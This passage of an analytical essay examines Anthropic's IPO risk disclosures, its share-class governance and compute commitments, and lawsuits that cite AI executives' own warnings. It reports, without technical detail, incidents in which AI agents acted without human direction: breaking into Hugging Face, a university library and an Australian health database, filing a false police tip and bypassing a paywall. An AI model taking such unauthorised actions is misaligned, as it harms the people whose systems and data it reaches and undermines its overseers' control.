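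Many buyers probably never read the warnings, since the prospectus runs to nearly 240,000 words. Those who did may have had a sensible reason to ignore the part about extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, she expects $100 of Anthropic shares to become $120 and $100 of bonds to become $105. Allowing for the chance of extinction, the shares are worth $108 on average and the bonds $94.50. The shares are ahead by the same proportion as they would be without the risk, because extinction costs her everything whichever she owns. Zvi makes this point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds. She might spend the money instead of investing it, or refuse on principle to finance the danger, but the extinction risk gives her no financial reason to prefer the bonds.

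Smaller disasters do give an investor a reason to avoid Anthropic's shares. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate issue was how misbehaving models could affect the company's ability to grow. A break-in that frightened customers could hurt the shares without affecting government bonds. Investors might therefore read the pages on misaligned models closely and skip those on extinction, and the share price would not show whether they had.

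Researchers could learn more by giving investors versions of a prospectus with and without the warnings and asking what they would pay for the shares. The sale shows only that the warnings did not prevent Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion. Still, a company that stays quiet about catastrophic risk can no longer say that disclosing it would make raising money impossible.

### Who holds the votes

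On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to give in to business pressure. His best protection against that pressure is the company's unusual set of share classes, which Zvi describes.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Votes on ordinary matters, but can't outvote Class F |
| F (a single share) | The founders, collectively | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares exist |
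| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors who will together form a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | Votes on special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | No votes, though the shares become Class A when the holder sells them |

If every public shareholder wanted to replace Amodei for delaying a model, the founders could still outvote them. This makes his promise more credible than at an ordinary listed company, where an impatient fund can gather allies and force a vote. The employees' votes may help too, because they go mostly to people who have promised to give shares away and so have less to gain from a high share price.

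But the arrangement that protects the founders from shareholder pressure to break the promise also prevents shareholders from enforcing it. The Trust is the obvious check, but Zvi says the founders and employees can overrule it together. It will gain real control once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic's shares now give seven founders most of the power over the company's decisions about AI, although Amodei said in the 2025 interview with CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions.

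### Pressures that votes can't block

Shareholders who can't vote Amodei out can still push the share price down by selling. When Anthropic was private, its valuation changed only every few months, when it raised money. Now its roughly 5,300 employees can see every day what a decision has cost them. A hypothetical engineer with 50,000 shares would have had about $4.85 million at the close on the first day. If a long pause cut the price by 20%, she would lose $970,000. She might accept that for the sake of safety, but her colleagues might leave for a rival, and Anthropic would find it harder to recruit people by offering shares. The founders have far more at stake, even after the 80% they have pledged to give away.

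Anthropic's suppliers are a more serious source of pressure, because its contracts with them bind the founders regardless of shareholder votes. The company's commitments for computing power were $518 billion in the September draft, close to $800 billion in The Irish Times' account of the October prospectus, and about $895 billion by the listing. New contracts probably explain some of the increase, and different ways of counting probably explain some of the rest. The $81.3 billion from the share sale covers 9% of the latest figure. Together with the $131.7 billion Anthropic held in June, it covers less than a quarter.

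The rest has to come from future revenue or from further borrowing and share sales. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion would come to $89.5 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI business alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, Hindustan Times reports. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

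Some of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. Missing certain payments could also put the company in default on other agreements. It might then have to repay debt early, and it might lose access to the computers.

If Anthropic paused the training of a new model, it could still use all those computers to serve customers or do safety research. It could therefore afford a delay of a few weeks, and its shares rose when Amodei announced one eleven days after the listing. A year without a better model would be much harder, because customers can cut their spending quickly and rivals would be releasing improvements, while Anthropic would still owe the payments it has committed to. It made those commitments before Amodei gave his promise, and sized them for a business that keeps growing fast.

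Anthropic could strengthen the promise by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries and payments if it pauses training for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for that right, and a company that never expected to pause would have little reason to pay for it. Outsiders could also check for the clause if Anthropic disclosed it.

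## The lawsuit that uses the warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, six days before Anthropic priced its shares, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop the leading AI companies from building more capable models. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Much of their evidence comes from warnings by the companies' own leaders.

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They accept the warnings as true, writing in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Critics who call the warnings marketing need not care whether the executives believe them, but the plaintiffs' case depends on the executives having meant what they said. The plaintiffs' lawyer Matthew Platkin,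 a former attorney general of New Jersey, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

### The legal route

Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, so people often use the statute to enforce rules that would be hard to sue under directly. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or get their money back, but not damages.

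The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have broken into other people's computers without a human telling them to, and their developers can't reliably prevent it.
2. This endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property. If it affects enough people, it is a public nuisance.
3. A company that creates a public nuisance in the course of business is competing unfairly.
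4. A court can order it to stop, and can forbid what it plans to do next.

According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the groups also say the companies have violated California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which would be the most obvious defence if an agent escaped from a test.

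A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association, as long as the money wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself, so this requirement may not be hard to meet.

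The order the plaintiffs want would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. It would also bar AI from directing AI research autonomously. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that existing products would stay on sale. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at mathematics than its predecessor but worse at hacking counts as "more capable".

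### What the executives said

Courts usually exclude statements made outside court, but they make an exception for a party's own words. The groups use the companies' warnings mainly to show that the companies knew of the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) says the central allegation is that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks.

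| Speaker and date | What the plaintiffs quote or report | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, October 2014 | Developing AI is "summoning the demon" | About a year before he co-founded OpenAI |
| Sam Altman, February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | A personal blog post, before OpenAI existed |
| Altman, June 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | A conference remark, also before OpenAI existed |
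| Altman, October 2016 | He prepares for survival because AI might attack | A *New Yorker* profile, in which he also mentioned a synthetic virus and nuclear war |
| Musk, April 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | A television interview |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | AI that matches people could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity" | A research paper on preventing severe harm |
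| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | A chance of about 25% that things go "really, really badly" | He put the chance that things go well at 75% |
| Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | An amended version of its prospectus |

Altman's most famous remark has circulated for years without its hedges. He said that he thought AI would "probably, most likely, sort of" lead to the end of the world, according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Tamlyn Hunt wrote that essay to explain his own lawsuit against the company, and in the longer text that Today Headline published under the same title, he conceded that Altman was probably joking. Lawyers used the shortened remark in a 2023 class action to accuse OpenAI of disregarding the risks, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection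 practices*.

The plaintiffs also combine two statements that Amodei made more than two years apart. They cite his 25% estimate and then write that "this threat" includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source for that is a report from July 2023. He may well have had such attacks in mind in 2025 too, but he did not say there was a 25% chance of one.

Mark Zuckerberg's statements give them less evidence. They quote him acknowledging "many important concerns", including whether humanity will keep control of superintelligence. But listing a concern doesn't show that he thinks it likely, and Athrappully notes that Zuckerberg wrote in August that AI will benefit humanity.

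The plaintiffs also cite former employees. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the risks were worse than a nuclear power station meltdown, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. His words are not OpenAI's, so they don't count as an admission by the company, but he could testify about what people there knew.

### Does a warning prove knowledge?

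A company can warn about AI in general without admitting that one of its products is defective, just as a car maker can say that cars kill people without admitting that the brakes on one of its models fail. In California's lead paint case, an appeals court in 2017 held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there. By contrast, most of the AI executives' warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet. In 2015, for example, Altman could not have known about a defect in a product that OpenAI had not made.

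The plaintiffs can reply that the defect is general. They write that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If the defect is this lack of control, general admissions are relevant. A judge would still want to know how likely the lack of control is to hurt people, and how badly.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is much better evidence than anything Altman said in 2015. In August the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Athrappully. It was describing something its own systems had done, and any company that continued in the same way afterwards could hardly call a repeat unexpected.

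The complaint's opening paragraph describes five incidents, all involving systems from OpenAI or Anthropic: the Hugging Face attack, an attempt to break into a university library, access to an Australian health database, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote counts. They therefore do little to show what Google, Meta or SpaceX knew about their own models, so the plaintiffs need the general warnings more against those companies.

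The companies could argue that their leaders exaggerated. That would defeat the claim that they knew of a grave danger, but it would also concede what their critics have said for years, and Anthropic would have to explain the warnings in its prospectus. They will more likely say that the warnings were sincere but conditional. Amodei has already told CBS News that the danger depends on whether developers build AI in the right way (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

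That defence gives the plaintiffs reason to ask which way Anthropic is building AI. Evan Hubinger's public statement that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would then be awkward for Anthropic, perhaps more so than Amodei's 25% figure.

### Whether a court would order a freeze

Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, had already tried something similar. In May 2025 he asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He too relied on warnings from OpenAI's leaders. The court dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), for lack of standing. It found that the harms he feared were too speculative and that he had not shown they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

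The judge also agreed with OpenAI that an injunction might achieve nothing, because companies with comparable systems could continue operating in the state. This is the same replaceability argument, used here as a reason to keep a case out of court. If judges applied it to one company at a time, every developer could cite the others, and nobody could sue any of them.

The San Francisco plaintiffs are in a better position. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and suing five companies at once answers much of the objection about rivals, though Chinese developers could carry on. The plaintiffs can also point to intrusions that have already happened. Hunt got permission to amend most of his claims, and OpenAI was still opposing his request for an injunction that October, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*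 (2025).

Their harder problem is the breadth of the order they want. California courts can forbid a threatened nuisance before it does any damage, but a judge normally wants good evidence that the harm is coming and tries to tailor the order to that harm. Break-ins during tests would support an order to isolate the tests and monitor them properly. A freeze on all more capable models would need evidence of the larger danger, which is mostly argument and expert opinion. OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

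The plaintiffs' best reply is that waiting for better evidence makes no sense if the harm can't be undone. That principle is sound for a legislature or a cautious company, but judges are likely to be uneasy about it, because almost anyone can describe a technology that might end the world, and courts would have to decide which descriptions to take seriously.

Courts may prefer to leave that to legislators. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. In Hunt's case, the judge quoted an earlier ruling against people who had sued over AI's risks to humanity, in which the court reminded them that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". OpenAI had also argued that Hunt's complaints were political questions, but the judge didn't need to decide that.

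The companies can also argue that California considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure, not a halt. This helps them but isn't decisive, because requiring companies to report what they do doesn't mean approving all of it. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill would, for three years, block state laws that regulate AI development but not laws that apply to businesses generally, according to MBHB's *AI News Roundup*. The Unfair Competition Law is a general law, but a court order to stop developing models would look a lot like regulation of AI development.

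Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By early December 2026, no court answer from the companies, hearing or ruling had been reported. A complete freeze looks unlikely, but the plaintiffs could still gain a good deal if the case survives long enough for them to demand internal documents, which would show whether the executives said the same things in private.

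### The states quote the reassurances

Florida and eight other states have also sued OpenAI, but they rely mostly on reassurances about safety rather than warnings. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). If Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* (2026) is right, the state also contrasts OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety with the 1% or 2% it allegedly devoted.

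In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. OpenAI had replied that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Arizona also argues that OpenAI let commerce overshadow its original public-interest mission (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

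These suits are mainly about present harms such as self-harm and violence, but the states also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

Some plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of saying its product was safe, and others cite its leaders' warnings that AI might kill people. Both groups could be right, since a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager heard the reassurance and a Senate committee heard the warning. But this puts the company in a bad position, because lawyers for each group can use the statements that the other has collected.

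### Tobacco, oil and public denial

In 1954 American cigarette makers published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying they believed their products were not harmful to health. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had defrauded the public by denying that smoking caused disease. Their internal documents proved they had known for decades that it did.

Warning labels, by contrast, turned out to help the cigarette industry. Congress required them from 1966, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law blocked many claims that the companies should have warned smokers more clearly, though not claims that they had lied.

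Several states make a similar accusation against oil companies. Hawaii's suit is about "decades of deceptive marketing practices", according to the Hawai‘i Department of the Attorney General's *News Release 2026-17* (2026). The US government tried to stop Hawaii from suing, but a federal court dismissed the government's case because the harm it feared was hypothetical. Hunt had much the same problem.

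AI executives have described the dangers of AI to Congress, to investors and on television, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding those dangers as the tobacco companies did. The plaintiffs complain that the companies' actions don't match their words. That is not deception, so the plaintiffs have had to use nuisance law. The tobacco comparison fits the states' cases better, because the states allege that OpenAI reassured customers about risks it knew of.

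### Whom a warning protects

In product liability law, manufacturers have a duty to warn of dangers they know or should know about. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. A warning is a good defence if it lets the reader avoid the harm. For example, someone who reads that a ladder holds 100 kilograms can leave a heavy toolbox on the ground. But a company generally can't use a label to excuse a danger it could reasonably have designed out.

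A warning protects the company much less against claims by people who never chose the product. In 1969 California's Supreme Court let people in one car sue the maker of another car that had swerved into theirs, apparently because of a defect. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

The effect of a warning about AI therefore depends on who is hurt. An investor who read Anthropic's prospectus can hardly complain that she wasn't told about the danger. A business that used Claude despite clear instructions about its limits has a weaker case than one that received no instructions. But the Philadelphia police had not agreed to receive a false tip, and patients in an Australian health database had probably never heard of the agent that got into it. Telling them in advance would not have helped. Against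 such people, a warning gives the company almost no defence and helps to prove that it foresaw the harm.

Warnings of extinction are an extreme case, because nobody can avoid extinction by declining to use ChatGPT. They are useful only if they lead voters, governments or the companies to act. Amodei makes a good argument that developers have a duty to speak, but their duty goes beyond speaking, since the people he is warning can't protect themselves and his company can at least change what it builds.

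### The incentive to say less

If plaintiffs can use a company's candour against it, its lawyers will advise it to be less candid. The result is more complicated than silence, as some invented figures show.

| What the company does | Chance of losing a later lawsuit | Cost if it loses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies a danger and warns of it | 6% | $10 billion | $600 million |
| Studies it and hides what it finds | 4% | $30 billion | $1.2 billion |
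| Avoids finding out | 3% | $10 billion | $300 million |

Concealment is the most expensive choice here because a jury that finds a cover-up can award punitive damages, as happened to tobacco companies. The cheapest choice is not to look for dangers at all. Courts can correct this incentive by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about. If that raised the chance of losing in the last row to 7%, the expected cost of ignorance would be $700 million, and the honest company would have the lowest expected cost.

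A worse effect may be that companies keep issuing vague warnings but stop publishing specific ones, which are the only ones outsiders can learn much from. A cautious lawyer might leave "AI could be catastrophic" in the chief executive's speech, because it is poor evidence of any particular defect. The same lawyer would worry far more about a detailed report of how an agent escaped, what it did and why nobody noticed for days.

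Mandatory reporting helps because companies can't legally keep quiet about an incident. Legislators could also copy a rule from US aviation. People suing over a plane crash can't use the federal investigators' conclusions about its cause as evidence, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would stop plaintiffs from using a company's incident report as evidence against it, but they could still sue over the conduct it describes.

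Talking about a slowdown also carries legal risk. On 18 September four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under antitrust law. They argue that Amodei's essay on pacing offered an agreement and that his rivals accepted it by posting their approval the same day, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Their lawyers say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Two former senior competition officials think the companies need no exemption to work together on safety, but the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers a joint agreement to slow innovation much harder to defend. The nonprofits are suing all four companies for not stopping.

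### What this does to the marketing theory

The lawsuits show that warnings can hurt the speaker, which counts against the claim that the warnings are purely self-serving. Plaintiffs had used Altman's remark against OpenAI by 2023, so every executive who has issued a warning since then could have foreseen that it might appear in a complaint.

The lawsuit was a small cost, though. The court in Hawaii dismissed Hunt's case the same week Amodei gave his 25% estimate, and a company that gained customers or recruits from its warnings could easily afford a few failed lawsuits. Until a court lets such a case proceed, the warnings remain close to cheap talk.

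If such a lawsuit does proceed, later warnings might become better evidence of sincerity. In the earlier example of 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies, 150 issued a warning, and 60% of those were sincere. Suppose that, for fear of lawsuits, only 70% of all the sincere companies and 20% of all the insincere ones still warn. Then 90 companies warn instead of 150, but 70 of them, or 78%, believe what they say.

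That assumes lawsuits deter insincere warnings more than sincere ones, and they could easily do the opposite. If a company means its warnings, its internal emails will prove that it knew of the danger. A company that invented its warnings for publicity could defend itself against the nonprofits with emails proving that it didn't know, though customers and investors might then sue it for misleading them. Unless those suits are a real threat, holding companies liable for what they knew could silence the sincere ones first.
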